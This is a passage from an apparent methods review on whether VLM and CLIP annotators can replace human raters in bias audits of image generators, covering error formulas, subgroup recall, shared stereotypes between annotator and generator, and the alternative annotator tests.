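When the VLMs worked only from the proposals made without the image, they found 2 of the 16 cases of uncertainty avoidance that people had found. They agreed with people on 88.3% of decisions about this value, but in nearly all of those agreements both had answered that the image did not support it. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.20.

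### Hidden people and the choice to abstain

People and models also differ in how readily they guess. Contreras had an automated scorer decide whether the person in each image was a man, and one human rater answered the same question for 140 images. The two agreed on 135, with a kappa of 0.92. They typically disagreed about images with unclear cues, such as an obscured face, where the human rater was more likely than the model to infer a gender.

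In a yes-or-no task, this difference can only lower the model's measured share of men relative to the rater's. If the rater takes a hidden figure for a woman, the rater answers "not a man", and so does a model that infers nothing. They disagree only if the rater infers a man. If all five disagreements were of this kind, the model's share for the sample would be 3.6 percentage points below the rater's, about as far as Gen-4's share of men was from an even split.

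Models also differ from one another. On the gender stereotypes in IMPLICIT-Bench, Qwen3-VL answered "neither" for 27% of the neutral images and GPT-5.4 for 44%.

People are sometimes more cautious than models. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, people called half of the 60 image pairs a tie, which the VLMs rarely did. When people chose an image, the VLMs chose the same one in 22 of 30 pairs. People and VLMs mostly disagreed about how large a difference had to be to count.

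Some attributes, such as sexual orientation, are not visible in images. For stereotypes about sexual orientation, Qwen3-VL answered "neither" for 91% of the neutral images and GPT-5.4 for 95%. Dai and colleagues warn against treating the resulting low stereotype rate as a sign that the generator avoids the stereotype.

Auditors can build abstention into the human task as well. For *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026), three annotators first decided whether each video showed a recognisable person, and only then labelled perceived gender and race, with "Other" and "Can't answer" among the options. The majority answer became the label. An automated annotator with a different set of options would disagree with these labels even if it saw the same things in the videos.

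### Categories with unclear boundaries

Human and automated annotators sometimes see the same thing but label it differently. In Choi and colleagues' audit of objects, the human checker rejected 80 of the VLM's 1,040 labels, mostly over how to apply the labels rather than what the image showed. Recurring questions included whether lettering on a product was "brand text" or a "mixed text logo", and whether "surface material" meant the surface of the product or of the table under it.

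If the audit doesn't need to distinguish between the two kinds of lettering, merging them into one category removes that disagreement. Merging can't resolve the disagreement about the table, so the instructions have to specify which surface to label. The VLM's prompt also required it to choose the closest match when uncertain, so its labels couldn't show when a category fitted badly.

Race has the same difficulty, but with more at stake. Girrbach and colleagues used 648 images to test whether their classifier and human annotators disagreed about the same categories as two humans did. The patterns of disagreement were similar, which suggests that the classifier struggled with much the same boundaries as people did. More training can't settle a boundary that people don't agree on. But an auditor still has to check the counts, because a classifier could assign nearly all the borderline faces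 to one group while people divide them between two.

### Attributes that people overlook

Human labels also contain omissions, especially when annotators work through long lists. *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?* (Hrynenko, Baranouskaya et al., 2026) studied VISPR, a collection of photographs labelled for 67 kinds of private information. The labels record whether a photograph reveals a person's gender, for example, but not which gender. Only one person labelled each photograph, and each of the three annotators handled about 7,000.

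Hrynenko and colleagues ran three small open VLMs on 8,000 of the photographs and looked for cases where all three models marked an attribute as present but the human annotator had not. They found 523 such cases for age group and 382 for gender. In one photograph they show, the annotator had marked the people's gender and age group but not their height and weight, which were just as visible.

To find out who was right, two annotators re-examined 50 of these photographs for each of five attributes and discussed any disagreements. The models were right in 70% of cases for spectators at an event, 64% for age group, 40% for partly visible faces, 22% for hair colour and 18% for gender. If the samples are representative, the original annotators left out age group in about 335 photographs and gender in about 70, or around 6% and 1% of the photographs on which the three models agreed.

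Hrynenko and colleagues conclude that VLMs can help find attributes that people omit, including gender. The evidence is good for age group and spectators, but the models were wrong about gender in 41 of the 50 photographs. Some of these showed a person whose gender was not visible. Agreement between the three models did not mean they were right, since gender had the second-highest agreement of all 67 attributes.

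Most of the models' mistakes involved statues, drawings, dolls and animals. Hrynenko and colleagues counted these labels as mistakes because, under their rule, only living people have a gender or an age group. A different rule would have made many of these labels correct. Bias audits need a rule like this too, since a generated picture of a woman in an office may include a portrait of a man on the wall.

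### Deciding who is right

When a person and a model disagree, an auditor can't assume the person is right. The usual procedure is adjudication, in which someone re-examines the disputed images and decides the label.

The second look should be blind, so that the adjudicator doesn't know which label came from whom. Reviewers for *Whose Values Are Generated?* saw neither the source of a proposal nor the models' verdict on it. In *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, the human annotators didn't know whether an image came from the original generator or from the version meant to be less biased. This guards against seeing an improvement because one hopes for it.

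Choi and colleagues used a weaker check. Their annotator saw each label from the VLM and judged whether it was correct, which is faster than labelling from scratch but makes it easy to approve a doubtful answer. To guard against this, they planted wrong labels in about 5% of the items, and the annotator caught all the clear errors. This rules out careless approval but doesn't show how the annotator treated borderline labels, where a suggested answer has the most influence.

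An auditor who re-examines only the disagreements will also make the model look more accurate than it is. Each time the adjudicator sides with the model, the model's error count drops by one. The adjudicator never sees the images on which the person and the model made the same mistake, so the model's measured accuracy can rise but never fall. Including some images on which the person and the model agreed solves this and also keeps the adjudicator from guessing that every image is disputed.

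A third rater can settle a dispute between two, provided the raters work independently. This works well when one has made a mistake by accident, but less well when the two interpret the instructions differently, because the third vote then depends on which interpretation the third rater prefers. Using the automated annotator as the third rater would be worse still, because it would then be tested against reference labels based partly on its own answers.

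Discussion can reveal why annotators disagree, which a vote can't. For *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, four annotators with backgrounds in computer science, sociology and media studies labelled every image separately before they discussed their differences. The order matters because agreement measured after a discussion is weak evidence of how clear the images were. A confident annotator can also persuade the others of a wrong label during discussion.

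Written reasons make labels easier to check. Choi and colleagues required their annotator to give a reason for each judgment, and the scorer that Contreras used returns an explanation with each answer. But a model's explanation may leave out what determined its answer.

*How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) tested VLMs on matching 420 cropped photographs of faces to occupations. The models cited generic traits such as "smiling" both when they matched men to stereotypically masculine jobs and when they matched women to stereotypically feminine ones, so smiling can't explain why the choices differed. The researchers suspect that the models relied on visual cues they didn't mention and produced the reasons afterward.

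A VLM's stated reason for a score is still useful because the auditor can test it. If the reason is hunting trophies in the image, the auditor can edit them out and see whether the score changes.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

For a bias score, the direction of the errors can matter more than their number. Suppose two annotators each mislabel 100 of 1,000 images, so both agree with the reference labels 90% of the time. If the first annotator's errors are equally likely to label a man as a woman or a woman as a man, most of them cancel, and the typical net error is about √100 = 10 images, or one percentage point. If the second annotator's errors all label women as men, the share of men is 10 points too high.

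Generating more images reduces only the effect of random errors. With 10,000 images and a 10% error rate, random errors typically leave a net error of about 32 images, or 0.3 percentage points, while one-sided errors still shift the result by 10 points.

One-sided errors may even have reversed a finding in *Whose Values Are Generated?*. When the VLMs listed possible evidence from the prompt and then checked the images for it, five of the six generators seemed to favour tolerance of uncertainty. When the VLMs drew evidence directly from the images, four of those five seemed to favour certainty. The first method found far less of the evidence that people saw, which could explain the reversal if most of what it missed was on one side. The human review was too small to confirm this explanation, but the researchers trust the second method more.

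*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tests directly for one-sided errors. It uses pairs of images for the same prompt, in which one image matches the prompt but looks unusual, and the other looks typical but gets a detail wrong, such as the number of objects. CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well an image fits a text, rated the wrong image at least as highly in 71.6% of the pairs. Choosing at random would give about 50%, so the result reflects a preference for the typical image rather than noise. GPT-5 failed on 24.1% of the pairs, and human annotators failed on none.

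Humans scored perfectly partly because Roy and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear right answer. Their test also concerns how well an image fits a prompt, which is a different task from labelling gender or race. But an annotator with the same preference would tend to label a female mechanic as a man and a male nurse as a woman. Such errors would make a generator look more stereotyped than it is, and they would be most common on images that go against the stereotype.

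An auditor can look for a one-sided pattern by counting the disagreements in each direction, but a small validation sample may not contain enough of them. Even if all five of Contreras's disagreements went the same way, an annotator with no lean would produce that result one time in sixteen. High agreement makes this problem worse because it leaves fewer disagreements to count.

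## How errors on one group distort the measured bias

Suppose 95% of a generator's images show people from group A and 5% show people from group B. An automated annotator labels 98% of group A correctly but only 40% of group B. Its overall agreement with the reference labels is high, at 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 95.1%, but labelling everyone A would give 95%.

Out of 1,000 images, this annotator correctly labels 20 of the 50 people in group B and mislabels 19 people from group A as B. Its measured share for group B is 3.9%, only about a point below the true 5%, because the 19 false labels offset most of the 30 people it missed. Yet nearly half of the images it labels B show someone from group A. If an auditor used the same annotator on a generator that depicts both groups equally often, group B's measured share would be 21% instead of 50%.

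### From error rates to a measured share

Let p be a group's true share of the images, meaning its share on the reference labels. Let Se be the annotator's recall on the group, and Sp its recall on everyone else. (The letters stand for sensitivity and specificity, the terms for these two rates in medical testing.) The annotator gives the group's label to the members it recognises, a share of p × Se, and to the other people it mislabels, a share of (1 − p) × (1 − Sp). The measured share q is the sum:

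q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classical misclassification relationship and traces the standard way of correcting for it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Subtracting p gives the error in the measured share:

q − p = (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) − p × (1 − Se)

The two terms cancel at only one value of p. For the annotator above, that value is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.60), or 3.2%. The annotator overstates group B's share when the true share is below 3.2% and understates it when the true share is above 3.2%, with the understatement growing as the share grows. The error in the result can therefore change greatly from one generator to the next even if the annotator's error rates stay the same.

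Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested the formula on generated faces with human labels, about 9,000 from each of two older generators and 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. Women made up 64.2% of the faces from StyleGAN2, one of the older generators. A classifier that recognised 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men estimated the share of women at 61.0%. A weaker one, which recognised 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men, estimated it at 53.2%, which would make a clearly skewed generator look almost balanced.

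CLIP was more accurate and erred in the opposite direction. On real photographs, it recognised 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men. For the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", Stable Diffusion drew 18.6% women, and CLIP measured 20.3%. Men outnumbered women by more than four to one in these images, so mislabelling a small fraction of them noticeably raised the count of women, and CLIP missed too few women to offset this. When the prompt ended in "a person", the generator drew 54.8% women and CLIP's error was only 0.8 points.

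Teo and colleagues point out that some papers had reported fairness gains smaller than these errors. One method claimed a relative improvement of 2.35%, while the smallest relative error in the same set-up was 4.98%. Such gains should be treated with caution, but they may still be real. If an annotator has the same error rates on two generators, the difference between the generators' measured shares is the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1. For the better classifier on StyleGAN2, that factor is 0.93, so a real gain would look 7% smaller. The comparison becomes unreliable if the error rates differ between the generators, or if the score measures distance from a target.

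### When the ranking survives and when it reverses

Three cases show how annotator errors can affect a ranking. In all three, the annotator never labels a man as a woman, so Sp = 1 and the measured share of women is p × Se.

**(a)** The share of women in the images from five generators ranges from 10% to 50%. The annotator has the same recall on all five, recognising 60% of the women from each.

| True share of women | Measured share | True parity gap | Measured parity gap | Overall agreement |
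|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 40 points | 44 points | 96% |
| 20% | 12% | 30 points | 38 points | 92% |
| 30% | 18% | 20 points | 32 points | 88% |
| 40% | 24% | 10 points | 26 points | 84% |
| 50% | 30% | 0 points | 20 points | 80% |

The order of the generators is unchanged, so Spearman's rho is 1. But the balanced generator appears to be 20 points from parity, and a developer who raised the share of women from 40% to 50% would see an improvement of only 6 points. Overall agreement is highest on the most skewed generator, so an auditor who validated the annotator on that generator would be the most misled.

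**(b) Recall can differ between generators.** Suppose one generator draws 40% women, many of them in helmets or facing away, and the annotator recognises 60% of them. Another draws 30% women in clear portraits, and the annotator recognises 95%. The measured shares are 24% and 28.5%, so the second generator wrongly appears to draw more women. When the true shares are closer, a much smaller difference in recall can reverse the order. With true shares of 32% and 30%, recalls of 85% and 95% are enough.

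The same thing can happen when an auditor compares a generator before and after an update. If the share of women stays at 30% but clearer faces raise the annotator's recall for women from 60% to 95%, the measured share rises from 18% to 28.5%. The generator would seem fairer, but the update only made its pictures easier to label.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in text. Two language models judged the answers of two smaller ones, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but it scored 12.7 points lower under one judge and 11.5 points lower under the other. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma. The 95% intervals for both judges' estimates of the gap excluded zero, so the wrong ranking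 appeared statistically significant.

**(c) The same recall, but a score that measures distance from a target.** The annotator recognises 70% of women on every generator, and the score is |q − 0.5|. A generator with 50% women has a measured share of 35% and a score of 15 points. A generator with 70% women has a measured share of 49% and a score of 1 point. The balanced generator therefore appears far more biased than the one that is 20 points from parity.

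If we add generators with 55%, 60% and 65% women, the true gaps run from 0 to 20 points in steps of 5, while the measured gaps are 15, 11.5, 8, 4.5 and 1. The same labels give a rho of 1 for the shares and −1 for the gaps. The order reverses because these generators all draw at least as many women as the target, so when the annotator misses some of the women, the most skewed generators appear closest to 50%. In case (a), no generator exceeded the target, and the two rankings agreed. An auditor should therefore calculate rho on the score the audit will publish.

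### CLIP, GPT-4o and two human raters

*EquiSteer* presents a method for balancing a generator's output and mostly uses CLIP to measure how well it works. The paper then uses 600 images to test whether CLIP's errors affected the results. The images were divided equally between three attributes (gender, race and eyeglasses), two generators (Stable Diffusion XL and SANA-1.5), and versions with and without the method. Two raters from the laboratory that developed the method labelled every image separately, without knowing which version had produced it or what the models had answered. They could also answer "uncertain".

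The raters agreed almost perfectly on gender and eyeglasses, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.98. On race, they chose among white, black, Asian, Indian and Latino, and agreed on 79% of Stable Diffusion XL images and 80% of SANA images. GPT-4o matched each rater on race at least as often as the raters matched one another. CLIP matched them on only 48% to 55% of the images.

After checking GPT-4o in this way, the researchers used its labels as the reference for a larger set of about 1,600 images for each generator and attribute. They also added age and body type, which the human raters had not labelled. In the table, each gap is the average distance from equal shares, and the last two columns show the percentage by which the method appeared to reduce it.

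| Generator and attribute | CLIP agrees with GPT-4o | Group CLIP recognises worst | Original gap, CLIP | Original gap, GPT-4o | Reduction, CLIP | Reduction, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, gender | 98.4% | male, 98% | 0.399 | 0.415 | 40% | 41% |
| SDXL, race | 59.5% | white, 26% | 0.145 | 0.243 | 35% | 65% |
| SDXL, eyeglasses | 67.8% | with glasses, 48% | 0.282 | 0.289 | 39% | 69% |
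| SDXL, age | 71.7% | young, 50% | 0.274 | 0.263 | 41% | 72% |
| SDXL, body type | 54.1% | slim, 45% | 0.327 | 0.257 | 39% | 62% |
| SANA, gender | 99.7% | female, 99% | 0.474 | 0.480 | 69% | 70% |
| SANA, race | 45.7% | white, 5% | 0.216 | 0.286 | 41% | 59% |
| SANA, eyeglasses | 87.1% | with glasses, 79% | 0.309 | 0.269 | 29% | 39% |
| SANA, age | 73.1% | young, 51% | 0.382 | 0.394 | 76% | 74% |
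| SANA, body type | 56.0% | average, 54% | 0.392 | 0.365 | 27% | 43% |

CLIP was nearly flawless on gender, so an auditor who tested only that would have missed its errors on race. It recognised 26% of the white people in images from Stable Diffusion XL and 5% of those in images from SANA, and often labelled them Latino or Asian instead. A likely reason is that web captions seldom mention that someone is white, so CLIP had little chance to learn the word as a description of a person.

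The formula shows why CLIP's low recall for white people hid so much of the bias. The human raters saw white people in 68% of the original images from Stable Diffusion XL. With a recall of 26%, CLIP would correctly label white people in only about 18% of all images, so the most over-represented group would seem close to the 20% target for five groups. For SANA, the same calculation turns 66% into about 3%, so white people would seem badly under-represented. These estimates are rough because they leave out anyone CLIP wrongly labelled white, and because the recalls come from GPT-4o's labels on both versions of each generator.

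SANA's measured race gap of 0.216 is not very far from 0.286, but much of it probably comes from the wrong groups. With more than two groups, the auditor needs to know where the missing people went. If c(i, j) is the share of group i that the annotator labels as group j, the measured share of group j is

q(j) = sum over all groups i of p(i) × c(i, j)

Each time CLIP labels a white person Latino, the measured white share falls and the measured Latino share rises. The gap measures how far both shares are from the target, but not which group's share is too large.

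For eyeglasses, SANA was further from the target than Stable Diffusion XL by CLIP's labels, but closer by GPT-4o's. CLIP had detected glasses on 79% of the people wearing them in SANA's images and only 48% in Stable Diffusion XL's. The true difference between the generators was small, so this reversal matters less than the errors on race.

### Are CLIP's errors always on the safe side?

The researchers conclude that CLIP's figures are conservative because, for every attribute, the method reduces the gap by at least as much when measured with GPT-4o's labels. This holds in nine of the table's ten comparisons. The exception is age on SANA, where the reduction is 76% with CLIP and 74% with GPT-4o, a difference too small to matter by itself.

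A bigger problem is that the error is "conservative" only as an estimate of the method's effect. CLIP overstated the original gap in four of the ten comparisons, including body type on Stable Diffusion XL, where it measured 0.327 and GPT-4o measured 0.257. An overstated gap could cause a company's product to fail an audit.

A poor annotator does not necessarily understate improvements. Suppose a method raises the share of women from 10% to 70%, and the annotator recognises 70% of them. The true gap from an even split halves, from 40 points to 20, while the measured gap falls from 43 points to 1. CLIP mostly understated the effect here because of which groups it failed to recognise and how common they were in these images. With another generator or method, its errors could overstate the improvement.

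GPT-4o's labels aren't a perfect standard either. It labeled about a fifth of the race images "uncertain", and the researchers dropped them, leaving 1,287 for Stable Diffusion XL and 1,291 for SANA. If it used that label more often for some groups than others, the gaps for the remaining images differ from those for the full set. Its race labels also matched one rater's 95% of the time for each generator, but the other's only 83% and 86% of the time. The reference for race is therefore closer to one person's judgment than to a consensus of two.

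These weaknesses don't make CLIP's race labels any more usable, because those labels agreed with each rater on at most 55% of images. The human labels also support the larger estimates of the method's effect, with the race gap falling by 67% on Stable Diffusion XL and 78% on SANA. But 50 images per version, pooled across eight professions, are too few to establish whether the exact figure for Stable Diffusion XL is 65%. There are no human labels for age or body type.

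### Groups within groups

Recall on women is an average over all the women in the images, so it can hide much lower recall on some of them. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) recounts the best-known example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 test of commercial gender classifiers. Error rates reached 34.7% on darker-skinned women but were 0.8% on lighter-skinned men.

*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) found even larger errors on generated faces. The classifier DeepFace labelled at least 98.5% of men correctly, but only 32.5% of Black women from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 58.5% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5. A second classifier, InsightFace, labelled 39.5% and 58.5% of these women correctly. A third, FairFace, labelled at least 95.5% of women correctly in every racial group, so the faces were not especially hard to classify.

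Suppose both versions of Stable Diffusion generated equal numbers of Black women and Black men. DeepFace would label about 17% of the Black people from the older version as women, and about 30% from the newer one. An auditor would report that both versions under-represent Black women and that the newer one had improved a lot, but both findings would be due entirely to DeepFace's labeling errors.

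These errors would barely change overall accuracy. If Black women appear in 2% of the images, mislabelling two-thirds of those images lowers overall agreement by only 1.4 percentage points. A random sample of 1,000 images would include about 20 images of Black women, and a sample of 140, the size Contreras used, would include about three. An audit that reports results for Black women therefore needs to check the annotator's accuracy separately on images of Black women.

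*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested recent VLMs on 2,000 photographs from FairFace, with about 142 for each combination of seven racial groups and two genders. All the models had trouble with the Latino and Southeast Asian categories. Two models that shared a training process and image encoder but had different language models tended to assign the misread faces to different groups. If two such models were used as annotators, they could have the same recall on Latino faces and still disagree about which other group was over-represented.

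The paper warns that its reference labels record perceived race, and that both categories overlap visually with neighbouring ones. People may therefore also disagree about some of the images the models mislabelled. Similarly, the race classifier of Girrbach and colleagues agreed with two people about as well as they agreed with each other (an average kappa of 0.64, compared with 0.65 between the two people).

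Recall can also be zero by design. An annotator that must answer "man" or "woman" has no label for people whom viewers see as neither, so their measured share will be zero however often the generator draws them.

### Errors that the annotator and the generator share

An annotator's errors are particularly hard to detect when they follow the same stereotypes as the generator, which can happen if both were trained on similar images and captions. Girrbach and colleagues measured how often thousands of words for social roles, such as "sailor", appear with pictures of women in the web collection LAION-400M. They compared these figures with gender associations in CLIP models trained on that collection, and with the share of women that Stable Diffusion drew for the same words. In a linear fit, the LAION-400M figures predicted roughly 60% to 70% of the variation in both. When captions connect a role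 with men, the generator therefore tends to draw men for it, and the annotator tends to associate it with men.

Developers can also link the generator and the annotator directly. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied reward models such as CLIP, which score images so that developers can select or improve a generator's output. On sets of images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender, the scores for occupations tended to follow women's actual share of those jobs in the United States. When the researchers adjusted a generator's output to raise its CLIP score, more than 26% of the images that had shown women came to show men, even though the prompts didn't specify gender. A developer who tunes a generator with CLIP and then audits it with CLIP relies on closely related associations in both steps.

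The annotator's default can also favour one gender regardless of the stereotype. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* tested four small open VLMs on generated pictures of faceless or hidden workers in 15 occupations, after removing any that showed the person's gender. The models had to guess "male" or "female". All four answered "male" for every firefighter, as the stereotype predicts. But they also answered "male" for 88% to 97% of hairdressers and 72% to 97% of babysitters, although women hold more than 90% of both jobs in the United States. Makeup artist was the only occupation they consistently labelled female.

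In an audit, an annotator that labels hidden people male by default would have opposite effects on different occupations. Suppose a fifth of the images for each prompt show a hidden person, and the rest show only male mechanics and only female nurses. The annotator would label 100% of mechanics male but only 80% of nurses female. The generator would then appear to stereotype mechanics more strongly than nurses, although the readable images are equally one-sided.

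Checking one of these VLMs' labels against another's would not help much, because all four make the same error. A prompt that lets them leave gender out would help more. When asked only what the person was doing, three of the four described nearly everyone without mentioning gender. The fourth, LLaVA, still called 80% of the delivery drivers men. Newer and larger models may guess differently, so an auditor should test the model they plan to use on images like these.

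Objects and backgrounds create a related problem. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict gender using only a list of the other objects in ordinary photographs. It was right 71% to 81% of the time on four datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained on such photographs can therefore use the objects to predict gender more accurately. Its recall on women would then be lowest for the generator that most often puts women in settings the model associates with men.

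Hirota and colleagues also showed that VLMs respond to such clues. They asked questions such as "Is this person selfish?" and compared the answers for men and women. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the measured gender difference for LLaVA-OneVision by 20% on average, though human viewers could still recognise the person's gender. These questions concern character rather than appearance, so the effect on gender labels could be much smaller.

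Roy and colleagues suspect that shared training data also explains why automatic scores are higher for typical images than for correct ones. For their pictures of people, the average CLIPScore was 0.68 for typical images with a detail of the prompt wrong and 0.54 for less typical images with every detail right. This is direct evidence of the pattern, but the training-data explanation, though plausible, has not been tested.

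There is also evidence against one version of the worry, that an annotator will favour generators from its own company. *IGenBench* (2026), which tests generated infographics, used models from Google, OpenAI and Zhipu AI to score the same ten generators. Every pair of rankings had a rho of at least 0.95. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 ranked third when Google's model did the scoring and fourth when OpenAI's did. But checking an infographic doesn't involve judging anyone's gender or race, and high agreement between the three models can't rule out errors common to all of them.

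### When a better F1 score means a worse result

Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) show in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* how shared errors can affect a finding even when the labels look accurate. They had four language models label 2,459 YouTube replies that people had already labelled. They gave each model five differently worded prompts, for 20 combinations of model and prompt. One task was to decide whether a reply was rational, meaning that it gave reasons.

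Most combinations matched the human labels on 84% or 85% of the replies. Yet the share of replies labeled rational varied widely between combinations, and it differed significantly from the human figure for all but four. The model labels also changed the study's conclusion. The human labels showed no significant difference in rationality between replies to satire and replies to other news. All 20 sets of model labels made the replies to satire look more rational, and most sets differed significantly from the human result.

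The models' errors were correlated. If 20 annotators each made independent random errors on 15% of the replies, all 20 would match the human label on only about 4% of them. The 20 models all matched it on about 20%. On the remaining replies, the models agreed with one another more than with people. Stolwijk and colleagues used simulations to compare explanations, and the best fit was a shared core of errors with random variation around it. A majority vote of the 20 would have removed the random variation and kept the shared errors.

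A researcher would normally choose the combination with the highest F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the annotator's positive labels that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Across all the concepts in the study, a higher F1 score was not associated with a less biased result. For rationality, combinations with higher F1 scores even tended to differ more from the human finding. The prompt wording that produced results closest to the human ones gave some of the least accurate labels. This shows that a good F1 score is not enough to rule out a biased result. It doesn't show that choosing by F1 usually makes an image audit worse, because the evidence comes from text, with a few models and a concept that people also find hard to judge.

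For example, a generator might draw 200 women and 800 men. One annotator labels 150 of the women correctly and mislabels no men. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 75% and its F1 score is 0.86, but it measures the share of women as 15% instead of 20%. Another annotator also labels 150 of the women correctly but mislabels 50 men as women. Its F1 score is lower, at 0.75, but it measures the share correctly as 20% because the 50 mislabeled men offset the 50 women it missed.

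## When replacement is justified, and how to combine people and models

An annotator's error rate can be low enough for one claim and too high for another. Suppose an automated annotator disagrees with the reference labels on 3% of a set of images. Even if every error goes the same way, each group's measured share of that set will be off by at most 3 percentage points. That is accurate enough to show that a generator draws far more men than women, but not to certify that the share of men is within 2 percentage points of a target. The annotator could also have missed every member of a group that makes up only 2% of the images.

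No single value of rho or kappa can therefore serve as a threshold. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, likewise note that no universal standard exists for F1 scores or correlations. An auditor can instead start from the claim, decide the smallest difference that matters and the smallest group to report on, and then work out what errors the audit can tolerate.

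Whether replacement is justified also depends on how the images will be used. Luna and colleagues point out that the same gender bias has different consequences in different settings. In their scheme, based on the risk tiers of the EU AI Act, forensic images for the police are high-risk, while educational and creative images are minimal-risk. It makes sense to require a more accurate annotator for the forensic images.

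### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues propose comparing the model with individual raters, to find out whether it represents the group at least as well as another person would. At least three people and the model label the same images, and the auditor then takes these steps:

1. Leave out one rater. For each image, calculate what share of the remaining raters gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the left-out rater. (For numerical labels such as skin tone, use the distance from the other raters' scores.)
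2. Count how often the model did at least as well as the left-out rater, and how often the rater did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the rater's figure, because the model is cheaper. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the reduced figure. If so, the model "wins" against that rater.
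5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if its winning rate, the share of raters it beats, is at least 0.5.

Suppose that, out of 100 images, the model is closer to the other raters on 5, the left-out rater is closer on 7, and they tie on 88. Counting ties for both, the model does at least as well on 93 images and the rater on 95. With an allowance of 0.15, the model only has to beat 80% instead of 95%, which it does easily (t = −3.7). Without the allowance, it would lose. A pass therefore means that the model is good enough given its lower cost, but doesn't show that it is as good as a person.

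The t-test needs at least 30 images, and Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100. With an allowance of only 0.1, the models in their experiments typically needed 100 to 150 images. The test also needs at least three raters, because with two it only measures which of them the model resembles more. Many bias audits have fewer than three. Contreras had one rater check the labels, and Lyu and colleagues had two annotators.

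Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, two of which used images. With simple instructions, at least one model passed on eight of the ten. On photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour, but the models struggled with those about shape. A pass on one attribute is not evidence about the others, so an auditor should test gender, race and age separately.

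### What pooling groups can hide

A model can pass this test while mislabelling every member of a small group. Suppose 95 of 100 images show group A and 5 show group B, and three raters label all of them correctly. A model that labels everyone A ties with each rater on 95 images and loses on 5. With an allowance of 0.1, t is about −2.3 for every rater, so the model wins against all three and passes.

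Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they found in scores for written summaries. There, 89% of the human scores were 5 out of 5, so a model that always answered 5 would have passed. They correct for it by weighting each image by the inverse of its group's frequency, so that every group counts equally. In the example, this lowers the model's figure from 95% to 50%, and the model fails. But the five images of group B now carry half the weight, which reduces the effective sample size from 100 to 19. Weighting therefore reveals the problem but doesn't make up for having so few images of group B.

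Pooling raters can also hide a model's failure in particular demographic groups. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) evaluated language models on conversations that people from 13 overlapping demographic groups had rated for safety. Four models passed with all raters pooled, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. This matters if an audit is meant to reflect how different viewers see the images, but less if it needs only a consensus label.

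### Problems in practice and a newer test

The original test works poorly when many people each label a few items. *STATe-of-Thoughts* had 288 raters who each judged ten pairs of arguments, too few for a useful t-test on any one rater. It discarded the winning rate and reported the average share of items on which the model did at least as well as the left-out person. That average describes the data adequately, but it doesn't show that the model passed the test.

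Researchers can also conclude too much from a model's agreement with human raters. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports that three people and a language model gave identical labels to 29 items, and concludes that the model is "statistically indistinguishable" from the annotators on that task. The perfect agreement is encouraging, but with only 29 items, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%.

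Unlike the original test, AltRA-Test doesn't require the same raters to label every item. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's label. Each time, it compares Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, for the human labels and the mixed set. The model passes if the mixed set's alpha is reliably no more than a small allowance below the human alpha. The allowance is 10% of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha. If human alpha is 0.80, the disagreement is 0.20 and the allowance is 0.02.

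Omar and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the correct labels. The new test accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated people when it had 100 items, and 98% when it had 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate models. It also accepted more of the good models than either of two earlier tests did at the same rate of wrong acceptances. Tasks with only two labels need more items, which matters for audits of gender.

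They then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. One image dataset also had reference labels from outside the test. On that dataset, 8 of the 9 set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test measures something useful, although the task was to sort pictures of animals and vehicles, which is easier than judging race.

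Because alpha corrects for chance, the model that labels everyone A would fail the newer test, with alpha dropping from 1 to about 0.48. But when there are several groups, a model can still pass while mislabelling a small one. Suppose an audit uses five racial categories, the smallest makes up 2% of the images, and human alpha is 0.75. A model that matches a typical rater on the other four groups but never recognises the smallest would lower alpha by at most about 0.02. The allowance is 0.025, so with enough images the model would pass.

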